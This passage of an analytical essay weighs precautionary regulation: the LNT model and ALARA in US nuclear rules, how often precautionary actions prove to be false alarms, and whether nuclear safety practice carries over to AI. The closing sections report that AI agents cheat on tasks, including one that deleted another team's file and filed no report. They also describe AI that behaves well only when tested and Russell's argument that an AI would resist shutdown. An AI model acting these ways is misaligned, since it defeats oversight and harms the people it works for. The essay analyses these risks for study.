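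The main evidence on cancer comes from the Life Span Study of survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. In a 2007 passage that the NRC quotes, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, said that the survivors' risk of solid cancers is proportional to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, chance and small biases increasingly hide any effect. Scientists therefore extrapolate the straight line from higher doses to lower ones, and the ICRP called the support for LNT from such studies "considerable, although not decisive". Scientists often make the line less steep at low doses, by a factor they choose partly by judgment, but it still runs all the way to zero.

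### Why small doses are hard to study

The NRC's own risk figures imply that a dose of one sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying from cancer. Suppose that 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv, or 0.01 sieverts. LNT then predicts

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 extra deaths

About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so researchers would expect 2,000 such deaths in a group this size without the radiation. The typical chance variation around that number (the standard deviation) is

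√(10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 40

The effect that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model predicts is an eighth the size of the variation in deaths. If researchers counted exactly 2,000 deaths, the result would be compatible with LNT, with no harm at all, and with ten times the harm LNT predicts.

A larger study would help, because the predicted deaths grow in proportion to the number of people, *n*, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. Suppose the extra deaths must be at least twice the chance variation to stand out. For a dose of *d* sieverts, this requires

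0.05*dn* ≥ 2 × 0.4√*n*

which simplifies to *n* ≥ 256/*d*².

| Dose to each person | People needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 mSv | 256 |
| 100 mSv | 25,600 |
| 10 mSv | 2.56 million |
| 1 mSv | 256 million |

Dividing the dose by 10 multiplies the required study size by 100. Even these numbers are too low, because the calculation assumes that researchers know exactly how many people would have died without the radiation. In practice they have to allow for smoking, diet and much else. In the example, radiation raises cancer deaths by only a quarter of 1 per cent. A slight difference in smoking between the exposed people and the comparison group could look like an effect of radiation or hide a real one, and recruiting more people does not remove this bias.

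A low-dose study that finds no harm is therefore weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that a study of 50 rats could not show that a low dose of dioxin was harmless.

### Evidence for and against a safe dose

Two large projects, the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) and the Million Person Study, try to address this problem by following radiation workers. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that their results so far support a linear relationship between total dose and the risk of some cancers, even at low doses. These results are important because workers receive their dose a little at a time, as the neighbours of a nuclear plant would, whereas bomb survivors received most of theirs at once. If the body fully repaired the damage from each small dose before the next one arrived, the workers' cancer risk should not have risen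 with their total dose.

The worker studies are unfinished, and the pattern holds for only some cancers. The studies cannot exclude a threshold below the doses the workers received, but they limit how high a threshold could be. A 2020 analysis of populations exposed to 100 mSv or less, which the NRC cites, concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv.

The case for a threshold comes mainly from biology. Cells repair damaged DNA, and badly damaged cells can destroy themselves. A small dose may also prompt cells to strengthen their defences. The NRC accepts that these mechanisms complicate a simple extrapolation, and that the margin of error at low doses includes zero harm. Some critics of LNT go further and argue that low doses are good for people, an idea called *hormesis*. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to stop using LNT as the main basis for its standards. Among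 other changes, the petitioners wanted to double the limit for workers to 100 mSv a year and give the public the same limit. The NRC refused in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for hormesis, and no authoritative advisory body supported using it in regulation.

People have biological defences against radiation damage, but a true threshold requires those defences never to fail at low doses. In 2012, NRC staff thought a threshold unlikely because either DNA repair would have to be totally effective or a single track of radiation would have to be unable to cause any effect. They also saw no reason for the body's later defences to treat tumours caused by radiation differently from other tumours. One person in five dies of a solid cancer, so those defences evidently fail quite often, and more damage gives them more chances to fail. This is a good argument against a perfectly safe dose,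 but it does not prove that risk is proportional to dose, because risk could fall faster than dose without ever reaching zero.

Regulators have also had to reconsider the threshold dose for cataracts. They long classed cataracts among the injuries that radiation causes only above a certain dose, but there is growing evidence that the threshold is lower than they believed, or that there isn't one.

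### How a default can be scientific

When the NRC built its current rules on LNT in 1991, it acknowledged that cancers from very low doses were "not firmly established". It adopted the model as a matter of policy, because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold. In 1977, the ICRP had called the assumption that harm is proportional to dose "deliberately cautious", and warned people to take great care with the resulting estimates when choosing between alternatives. For example, comparing a cautious estimate for radiation with a best estimate for coal smoke makes nuclear power look worse than it is.

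LNT is cautious, but it does not set an upper bound on the risk. Nobody has shown that the true risk at 10 mSv must be lower than LNT predicts, and the statistics allow for error in both directions. By contrast, physicists who assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch had good reason to think that the true rate was lower. The health physicist Amir Bahadori, quoted by Nuclear News, thinks that the NRC now describes LNT as more conservative than the main advisory bodies do.

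LNT is closer to an ordinary scientific extrapolation. Researchers fit a straight line to the data and extend it until they find evidence of a bend. The extension can be tested, at least partly, and the worker studies could have contradicted it. LNT is a cautious default because regulators act on the line while the question is open, instead of waiting for proof of harm at each dose. That is compatible with good science if they say which part of the line is based on measurement. An analyst would go beyond the evidence by reporting the five deaths in the example as a finding, or by reporting that there will be none.

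### From LNT to ALARA

Unlike LNT, which is a claim about the effects of radiation, ALARA is a rule of conduct. It requires people who use radioactive materials to keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" below the legal limits. The ICRP recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable" in 1959 and later changed the wording to emphasise reasonableness. In the United States, ALARA dates from 1971. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that a nuclear operator must stay under the limits and also keep trying to reduce doses.

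LNT implies only that a lower dose is slightly safer, not how much to spend on lowering it, so ALARA does not follow from LNT alone, though people often treat it as if it did. The NRC has published a value of $5,200 per person-rem, where one person-rem is one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. By that standard, a $50,000 shield is worth buying if it spares a repair crew 20 person-rem, at $2,500 each, but not if it spares them only 2, at $25,000 each. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, 2,000 person-rem causes one expected death, so the NRC's figure amounts to spending up to about $10.4 million to prevent a death.

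LNT therefore does not require anyone to reduce doses forever. Each person-rem does the same expected harm however small the individual doses are, which makes it easy to calculate when to stop. Doubt about LNT does not eliminate the reason for ALARA. An official who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that LNT is right, and that low doses are otherwise harmless, should halve the $5,200 per person-rem to $2,600.

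In practice, American companies have often gone past the stopping point. The NRC reports that they differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that their figures are generally well above its own. It also says people came to expect every available reduction, whether or not it was reasonable. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) gives an example from Kathryn Higley, the president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. To follow ALARA, a worker entering an area with radioactive material in the air might wear full protective equipment and a respirator. The equipment slows the worker down, and the resulting heat stress could do more harm than the radiation. If so, the worker misapplied ALARA, because wearing the equipment was not reasonable.

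### The order to reconsider

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA. The order said that they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", according to Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. Its example was making nuclear plants protect people from radiation below natural levels. This is a weak objection to LNT, since natural radiation may cause cancers too, but a better one to spending a lot of money on very small doses. The order also asked the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which no further protection would be needed.

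The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors and those of its contractors, removed ALARA from its rules without a public rulemaking. Zhang dates the rewrite to 2025, while the law firm Pillsbury dates the removal to January 2026 and says there was no direct replacement. One of the department's reasons was to reduce "economic and operational burdens", which is a reason to change a rule of conduct but has no bearing on whether LNT is true.

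The NRC, which the president had told to reconsider LNT, published a longer answer in July 2026. It found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation, and concluded that the "linear dose response model" was still the most appropriate basis for radiation protection. It also rejected using fixed limits alone, because scientists have not established a threshold for cancer. The agency did not find that LNT lacked a sound scientific basis.

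The NRC nevertheless proposed to remove ALARA from all its regulations and guidance. Under its replacement, a "graded approach", employers would have to take more precautions as doses approach the limit. In the examples given so far, they would have to provide radiation training to workers expected to receive 1 mSv a year and individually monitor those expected to receive 5 mSv. Below the limit, a company could decline further protection by showing that it would cost too much. The annual limits would stay the same, but a worker could receive up to twice the limit in one year if the five-year average stayed below it. Companies could also keep their existing programmes.

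In late July the NRC expected to finish the radiation rule within months. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the order became final in October, but that rule was about using test data from government reactor projects. The radiation rule still appeared to be a proposal in early December 2026.

### Whether ALARA needed repair or removal

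The NRC argues that "reasonable" is too subjective to enforce consistently. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) identifies this subjectivity as the industry's main complaint. The NRC defended the word in 2021, when it told the petitioners that ALARA did not require the lowest possible dose. It still thinks this reading is correct, but no longer believes that repeating it would change what inspectors and companies do.

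The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has made a similar argument. It describes ALARA as a way to balance the costs and benefits of reducing a dose, and complains that people instead use it to minimise doses, which "can lead to more harm than benefit". The Society is objecting to how people apply ALARA, so its argument could equally support clearer guidance or abolition.

The Union of Concerned Scientists sees no technical or practical reason to change how the NRC uses LNT or ALARA. One of its scientists, Chanese Forté, accused the government of following the wishes of the president and of companies that would profit from weaker rules. Her colleague Edwin Lyman wants the NRC to improve ALARA rather than eliminate it. He says ALARA became a political target because some people wrongly think it requires the lowest possible dose at any cost.

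Both sides therefore agree on what ALARA was supposed to mean, but disagree about whether the NRC can get people to apply it that way. The NRC's evidence that companies overspend supports its position. But ALARA's replacement also depends on judgment, since someone still has to decide which precautions are reasonable at each dose. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist and ICRP member who supports a graded approach, told Nuclear News that some of the changes might just be "a different type of subjectivity".

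### Keeping the science and changing the precaution

Under Hansson's three rules, the NRC can keep LNT and still require less protection without first finding an error in the science, because values may determine how much precaution a given body of evidence justifies. But the NRC must then accept that, according to LNT, the doses it stops trying to reduce still do some harm, and it has not done this consistently.

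It proposes, for example, to use "selected aspects" of the linear model while playing down the lack of a threshold. The model's line runs to zero, so it has no threshold, and the NRC itself found that the evidence does not establish a threshold. Choosing among the model's aspects is a decision about how much to worry about small risks, and the NRC could have defended it as such.

In its announcement, the NRC (2026) also described the dose limits as "well below levels associated with known health effects". This is defensible for the public limit, which would allow 70 mSv over 70 years, but misleading for the worker limit. Someone who received 50 mSv a year would reach 100 mSv in two years, a dose at which extra cancers are detectable among bomb survivors. After 20 years the total would be one sievert, which under LNT means a 5 per cent chance of a fatal cancer. When the NRC set this limit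 in 1991, it aimed to make the risk to radiation workers roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries. The NRC thought workers could accept the risk at the limit, and ALARA was meant to keep doses below it.

Average doses to American workers have been far below the U.S. limit. The ICRP recommends an average of no more than 20 mSv a year, but the NRC earlier declined to adopt that limit, partly because workers were already receiving less. Higley told McDermott that the United States may need to adopt the international limit if it drops ALARA. The NRC expects doses to stay low even without ALARA, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. The lower limit would seldom restrict anyone if doses do stay low, but workers would need it if the NRC is wrong.

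The NRC wants to raise its standard for radioactive emissions from nuclear plants from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. Over 70 years, the difference adds up to 10.5 mSv, almost the same as the dose in the worked example. If 10,000 people living near plants each received that dose, LNT predicts about five extra deaths, too few for any study to detect. The NRC says real doses would be much lower, because it calculates doses for a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site. That is a good reason to expect less harm, but finding no increase in cancers afterwards would not confirm it.

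The savings are also small. The NRC estimates that the proposal would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year, excluding benefits it could not quantify. The NRC values avoiding one person-rem at $5,200, so an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel out those savings. Spread across 100,000 workers, that is an extra 0.2 mSv each a year, or the dose from two chest X-rays. Bahadori argues that workers might also demand higher pay if their doses rose even slightly.

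Nobody will be able to count the extra cancers, if there are any. But the NRC has also predicted that doses will stay far below the limits. Employers' records could show within a few years whether that prediction is right, unless the NRC's proposed cuts to reporting leave too few records to check.

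## How often precaution turns out to be mistaken

Anyone who acts against hazards before proving them will sometimes act against one that does not exist. If precautionary assessment is to count as scientific, someone should check how often this happens. Researchers have found as few as 4 mistakes in 88 cases and as many as 13 in 31. These results differ largely because the researchers counted different things.

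### Fourteen late responses

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, which supplies information to the European Union's policymakers, published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of histories of 14 hazards, including asbestos, benzene and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects were understood well enough to judge how governments had responded. They asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what the authorities did about it, what their action or inaction cost, and what others could learn.

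All 14 cases were false negatives. The editors also wanted to include false positives and asked industry representatives to suggest some. The representatives pointed to an American publication with about 25 examples but did not accept an invitation to write up the strongest half-dozen, and the volume appeared without any false positives.

A collection like this can show that governments sometimes ignore good warnings, but not how often warnings are good. Someone who studied only houses that had burned down might find that neighbours had often smelled smoke, but would not learn how often people smell smoke when nothing is wrong.

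Many of the contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. Their involvement, which the editors disclosed, gave them expert knowledge, but people who spent years trying to get a warning heard are unlikely to think officials were right to wait.

The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added more cases of late responses, such as those to lead in petrol and to mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. It also added a specially commissioned chapter on false alarms, which the first volume lacked. Its editors took advice on topics from several bodies, among them the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy whose founders included Irving Selikoff, a leading researcher on asbestos disease.

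### Asbestos

The asbestos chapter, by Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, covers a century of mostly British evidence and official responses.

| Year | Evidence | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Factory inspector Lucy Deane reports the "evil effects" of asbestos dust | None |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among textile workers, and a London doctor describes a case of lung disease | A British inquiry leaves asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease |
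| 1911 | Experiments on rats give grounds for suspicion | Officials press for ventilation, but in 1912 and 1917 find too little evidence to go further |
| 1930 | 66 per cent of workers with at least 20 years' service have asbestosis, a lung disease | Dust controls in 1931, with two prosecutions by 1968 |
| 1955 | Workers exposed for at least 20 years have ten times the usual risk of lung cancer | No new rules until 1969 |
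| 1960 | South African doctors link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that is usually fatal within a year | The 1969 rules take no account of cancer |
| 1998–99 | Scientists have agreed for over a decade that all types of asbestos cause cancer | Britain bans asbestos |

Montague Murray, a London doctor, told the 1906 inquiry about a patient who had once worked in a room with nine other people and said that all nine had died at about thirty. Nobody checked his story, although tracing nine people would have cost little. Murray added that factories now took more trouble to control the dust, so the disease was less likely.

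Others repeated this reassurance for decades, and it was hard to refute. Asbestos diseases take roughly 10 to 40 years to appear, so workers who fell ill had always been exposed in an earlier, dustier period. By the time anyone could measure the effect of current conditions, those conditions had changed. Healthy old workers were also misleading evidence, because those who had died were no longer there to be counted. When Gee visited factories in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, people told him about the pensioners who came to the annual party.

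By the late 1990s asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 of 52,600 victims. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace, which campaigns on such issues, but the delay would have done terrible harm even if the true number were half as large.

Only part of this was a failure of precaution. By 1930, a government study had found the disease in two-thirds of long-serving workers, so protecting them no longer meant acting on weak evidence. After that, officials failed to enforce rules based on established science. The argument for precaution is strongest for the years before 1930, when better ventilation would also have prevented some cancers that nobody yet suspected.

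An outright ban in 1898 would have been harder to justify. Asbestos protected well against fire, and theatre fires had killed more than 2,000 people in the 1870s and 1880s. *The Lancet* still argued in 1967 that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. By then this claim badly understated the danger, and some American refineries had been using mineral wool instead since the 1940s.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

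In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as excessive precaution. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then national reviews, then journal articles.

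| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | Measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution had risks of its own | 6 | Removing nitrites from bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu vaccination |

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. But the 4 false positives among their 88 cases do not give an error rate, because many of the other 84 cases were not successes. Of the 32 cases with a clear verdict on whether the risk was real, 4, or one in eight, were false positives. Including the 32 unsettled cases, the rate would be 6 per cent (4 in 64) if all of those risks are real and 56 per cent (36 in 64) if none is.

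The unsettled group is large partly because scientists seldom conclude that something is harmless. A case can therefore stay "unsettled" indefinitely even if the suspected hazard does not exist. Hansen and Tickner report, for example, that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought the count of real risks was also too high. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) responded to an earlier version of *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox objected that the review treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and the lack of a known safe dose as a sign of real danger. Even if he is right, not all of the review's errors favour precaution. Hansen and colleagues listed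 mad cow disease as unsettled, although its link to a fatal human disease is a standard example of a hazard that people recognised too late.

Their treatment of nuclear power is weak. They argue that critics who call the fear of accidents excessive overlook radioactive waste and the high cost of nuclear electricity. Cost is a good reason not to build a reactor, but it has no bearing on whether the fear was justified. They also state that Rasmussen's estimates left out human error, but his team had found it to be one of the largest contributors to the risk.

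Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their sorting of the cases is partly subjective, and they published the full list so that others could repeat it. Critics of precaution had put these cases forward, so the sample should contain an unusually high share of false alarms, yet few of them were clearly false. But critics write about famous controversies, so the sample probably misses obscure false alarms, such as a small company dropping a harmless chemical because a regulator has doubts about it.

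Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a sample of warnings whose selection depended less on whether they proved true. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, he took 31 public warnings from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher had listed in 1977, and checked them against later knowledge. He judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken, a false-alarm rate of 42 per cent. Warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true.

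Mazur counted warnings, whereas Hansen and Tickner counted regulations, and regulators presumably ignore some of the weakest warnings. But they also disagree about individual cases. Hansen and Tickner listed seven alleged false alarms from Mazur's book and accepted none of them, in two cases because there had been no regulation.

### A mistaken alarm and a reasonable decision

The swine flu case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died. They had a new strain of influenza that resembled the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. As far as anyone knew, every new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

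The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials stopped the programme in December. Officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

The decision to buy the vaccine was still reasonable. The 1968 pandemic had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion, so by the threshold formula a fully effective vaccine was worth $135 million if the chance of a similar epidemic was above about 3.5 per cent. The decision to start injecting people is more doubtful. One adviser had suggested storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Storage could have delayed vaccination until too late, since in 1957 only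 about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. But a small British trial had already suggested that the virus was mild and not very contagious, which made waiting more attractive.

A count of false alarms cannot establish by itself whether people are too cautious. Someone who rightly acts on any hazard with a probability above 10 per cent, and faces many with a probability of 20 per cent, will take four unnecessary precautions for every necessary one. If regulators are wrong in only one case in eight, they are probably waiting for strong evidence before they act, as Hansen and Tickner also suspect. But this undermines their reassurance, because the record of regulators who wait for strong evidence is a poor guide to how many mistakes they would make with a lower threshold.

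### Leaving Fukushima

Reactor accidents are a real hazard, so a precaution against them is not a false positive in Hansen and Tickner's sense, but it can still do more harm than it prevents.

After the accident in March 2011, the Japanese government evacuated more than 100,000 people from the area around the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Local authorities have since certified more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture as related to the disaster. Many of the dead were old people who lost medical care or whose health declined after they left home. Certification, which entitles families to compensation, does not involve comparing the dead with similar people who stayed, and some of the dead had fled the earthquake or tsunami rather than the radiation. The number of deaths caused by the nuclear evacuation is therefore uncertain.

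Under the linear no-threshold model, with a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert, the evacuation would have had to spare 100,000 people an average of roughly 400 mSv each to prevent 2,000 deaths. That is 20 years' exposure at the international limit for radiation workers, and seems far more than the evacuation actually spared them. But in the first days nobody knew how much radiation would escape, so leaving quickly was more reasonable than staying away for years. Better care for hospital patients during the move would have preserved most of the protection with far fewer deaths.

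### Closing the reactors

Japan also shut down all its other reactors and burned more fossil fuel instead, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), later published as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), treated this as a natural experiment because the accident, rather than a change in household demand, had caused prices to rise. It found that people used less electricity as prices rose, and that more of them died in very cold weather. It estimated that these additional deaths outnumbered those from the accident. *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*, from the industry outlet World Nuclear News, reports that they also outnumbered the deaths from the evacuation.

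This is good evidence that the closures killed people, but the decision should be judged by comparing those deaths with the expected deaths from a future accident, since closing the other reactors could not undo the one at Fukushima. Suppose 50 reactors stood idle for four years, or 200 reactor-years. At the historical rate of one large accident in 6,900 reactor-years, the closures would have prevented about 0.03 accidents. They would have saved lives overall only if the next accident would have killed more than about 35 times as many people as the cold did. Japan's reactors may have been more dangerous than average before their flood defences were checked. That is a reason to close them for inspection, but it weakens with each plant that passes.

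There is a more detailed estimate for Germany, which closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and two more by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine-learning model on hourly power plant data, demand, weather and fuel prices to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the closures. They concluded that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. More than 70 per cent of this cost came from deaths due to air pollution. They estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes.

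These figures imply a value of at least $7.6 million per death, and a lower value would reduce the total substantially. In the published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They still concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

A rough check supports them. If there is one large accident in every 6,900 reactor-years, ten reactors would have one about every 690 years. To justify closures that cost €3 billion a year, that accident would have to cost about €2 trillion, more than half of Germany's annual economic output at the time. If the closures cost €8 billion a year, it would have to cost €5.5 trillion. Jarvis and his co-authors also counted the benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and found that it did not change the result.

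The most serious doubt is about what would have happened without the closures. Germany's coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while its renewable capacity more than doubled. The extra deaths are therefore those that would have been avoided if the reactors had stayed open and coal burning had fallen. The model appears to assume that wind and solar power would have grown just as much without the closures. If closing the reactors made politicians more willing to pay for renewables, the estimate is too high. The 1,100 deaths are also calculated, like the cancers that LNT predicts, and the individual victims cannot be identified.

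By Steel's consistency test, German officials should also have considered the foreseeable harm from coal smoke. They could have closed coal plants before reactors.

### Why the record is hard to read

Programmers spent the late 1990s correcting software that could not handle the year 2000, and little went wrong when the date arrived. People suggested this "millennium bug" to the European editors as an example of a false alarm. But if the repairs worked, the New Year would have been quiet whether or not the danger was real, so the outcome is not evidence either way. For the same reason, the lack of a disaster after the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safeguards for genetic engineering, does not settle whether the safeguards were needed.

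Even in the most famous success, it is unclear how much the precaution helped. In September 1854, when most experts blamed bad air for cholera, the London doctor John Snow persuaded the authorities to remove the handle of a water pump in Broad Street. The outbreak ended, but it had already been declining. Snow was also comparing cholera deaths among the customers of two water companies in south London, one of which supplied water polluted with sewage. This was much better evidence that dirty water spread cholera, because both groups lived through the same epidemic and only one drank the polluted water.

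Researchers can use the same kind of comparison to tell a successful precaution from an unnecessary one. They need to compare places that took the precaution with similar places that did not, preferably where the choice depended on something unrelated to the danger. The American swine flu vaccine was easy to classify as unnecessary because the epidemic also did not appear in the rest of the world, where the vaccine could not have stopped it. For the millennium bug, researchers could compare organisations that repaired their software with similar ones that did not.

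Laboratory work can also continue after a precaution has removed the hazard from daily life. In 1977 the US Congress required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind the cancer in rats did not seem to apply to people, and the warning was dropped. Their evidence did not depend on how many people had kept using saccharin.

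Neither method shows how well assessors judge risk in general. To find out, someone would have to keep a register of warnings as they arise, including those that nobody acts on, with a probability for each and a date for checking it. If assessors gave 200 independent hazards a probability of 10 per cent, about 20 should prove real, and fewer than 12 or more than 28 would suggest that their estimates were biased. Mazur's list is the nearest thing to such a register, but it has no probabilities.

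A register would be of little direct help with catastrophes that could happen only once, because there would be no comparison case and no way to collect 200 cases. Researchers could still check whether the people who issue such warnings have been right about smaller hazards.

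## Whether the nuclear precedent applies to artificial intelligence

Some researchers fear that people will lose control of future artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and that this could lead to human extinction. Nobody can check this warning against past cases, because such a disaster could happen only once. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has defended people who give this warning, comparing them to nuclear safety engineers.

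### Russell's argument

Russell compared people who warn about AI to nuclear engineers in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article based on his book *Human Compatible*. He was answering colleagues who treated such warnings as an attack on their field. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had likened worries about killer robots to the fears of weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Mark Zuckerberg had said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell replied that calling those who gave the warnings Luddites was like calling nuclear engineers Luddites for pointing out that fission has to be controlled, and he asked whether nuclear safety engineers were "against electricity". *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports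 that he made the same point four years later at a London festival, saying it was not "anti-physics" to warn that a neglected nuclear plant could explode.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nobody needed to call attention to AI's risks, because advanced societies have a culture of safety that will deal with them. Russell answered that such a culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. The history of nuclear power supports him. The advisers who realised in 1966 that a molten core might breach the containment building were part of the safety culture, and so were the reviewers who criticised Rasmussen's statistics.

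Russell also argued that an industry that neglects its risks will lose its benefits. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity per year as it had in the years just before Chernobyl. Accidents explain only part of this decline, since American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Governments' reactions to accidents, as in Germany, also contributed to the loss of benefits.

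The comparison shows that someone can name a technology's dangers without being hostile to it, but not that a particular danger is real or large. A campaigner who blames the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for autism could also say that he is not against medicine. Russell's case that the danger from AI is real therefore has to rest on his separate argument that people cannot specify their objectives completely, and that a capable machine pursuing a flawed objective will resist being switched off because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off.

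Nuclear safety engineers usually want the reactor to run, and Russell likewise wants safe AI and thinks it is possible. But in October 2025 he signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until it can be made safely, as Whitworth (2025) reports in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. Whether a ban is proportionate depends on the size of the risk, which the nuclear comparison does not establish.

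### How far the engineering carries over

Fermi could predict how his pile would behave because his theory had one crucial quantity, *k*, and he could test the theory while the pile was still harmless. AI developers have no equivalent of *k*. The *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, explains that AI used to resemble nuclear engineering. Designers combined parts they understood, and could usually predict whether a change would help. Developers now train neural networks by making quintillions of small adjustments to billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody understands how the finished system works. This makes AI less like a reactor but not safer, because people who cannot predict a system's failures are also poorly placed to rule them out.

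Probabilistic risk assessment depends on a reasonably complete list of the ways a system can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why the method is hard to apply to AI. A general-purpose system can fail in ways nobody has listed, a new model can suddenly change the probability of failure, and the harm depends on what people do with the system. Workshop participants also worried that AI systems can tell when they are being evaluated. If a system behaves well only during tests, its test record is useless in a fault tree, just as the record of a cooling pump that ran properly only during inspections would be.

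American regulators agreed on accidents that every reactor had to withstand, down to the share of iodine that would escape from the fuel. AI has no standard this specific. According to Jackson and colleagues, a California law, SB 53, defines catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and requires developers to publish assessments of them. The law sets a threshold for severity, but it does not describe an accident that a system must survive or set a maximum probability. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Companies have written their own thresholds for pausing a release or adding safeguards. These often use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon, and "meaningful" is as much a matter of judgment as "credible" was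 in reactor licensing.

AI in 2026 is closer to nuclear power in the 1950s than to nuclear power today, because engineers then also lacked an accident record and could describe a worst case but not estimate its probability. They responded with defence in depth, a series of protective layers that does not require anyone to predict the accident. AI developers can copy this approach, but its value depends on whether the layers fail independently.

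### Failures that can be counted

Some AI failures are now common enough to measure. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work, scored as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

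These rates are the nearest thing AI has to the failure rates of pumps and valves. Gray Swan runs the same tests on each new model and publishes the results, so anyone can see whether it is better. But outsiders cannot repeat the tests, because the company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The margins of error are still wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. More runs would narrow the margins, and runs are easy to add. A company could run an agent 30 million times, whereas confirming a reactor accident rate of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million reactor-years.

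A model's cheating rate does not give the probability of a catastrophe, however many runs it is based on. In a reactor study, a pump's failure rate gives the probability of one branch in an event tree, and the analyst knows roughly what would follow if the pump failed. Nobody has a comparable tree for AI, with a probability for each step from a deleted file to the loss of human control. A model that rarely cheats on office tasks might also behave differently when it has much more to gain by cheating.

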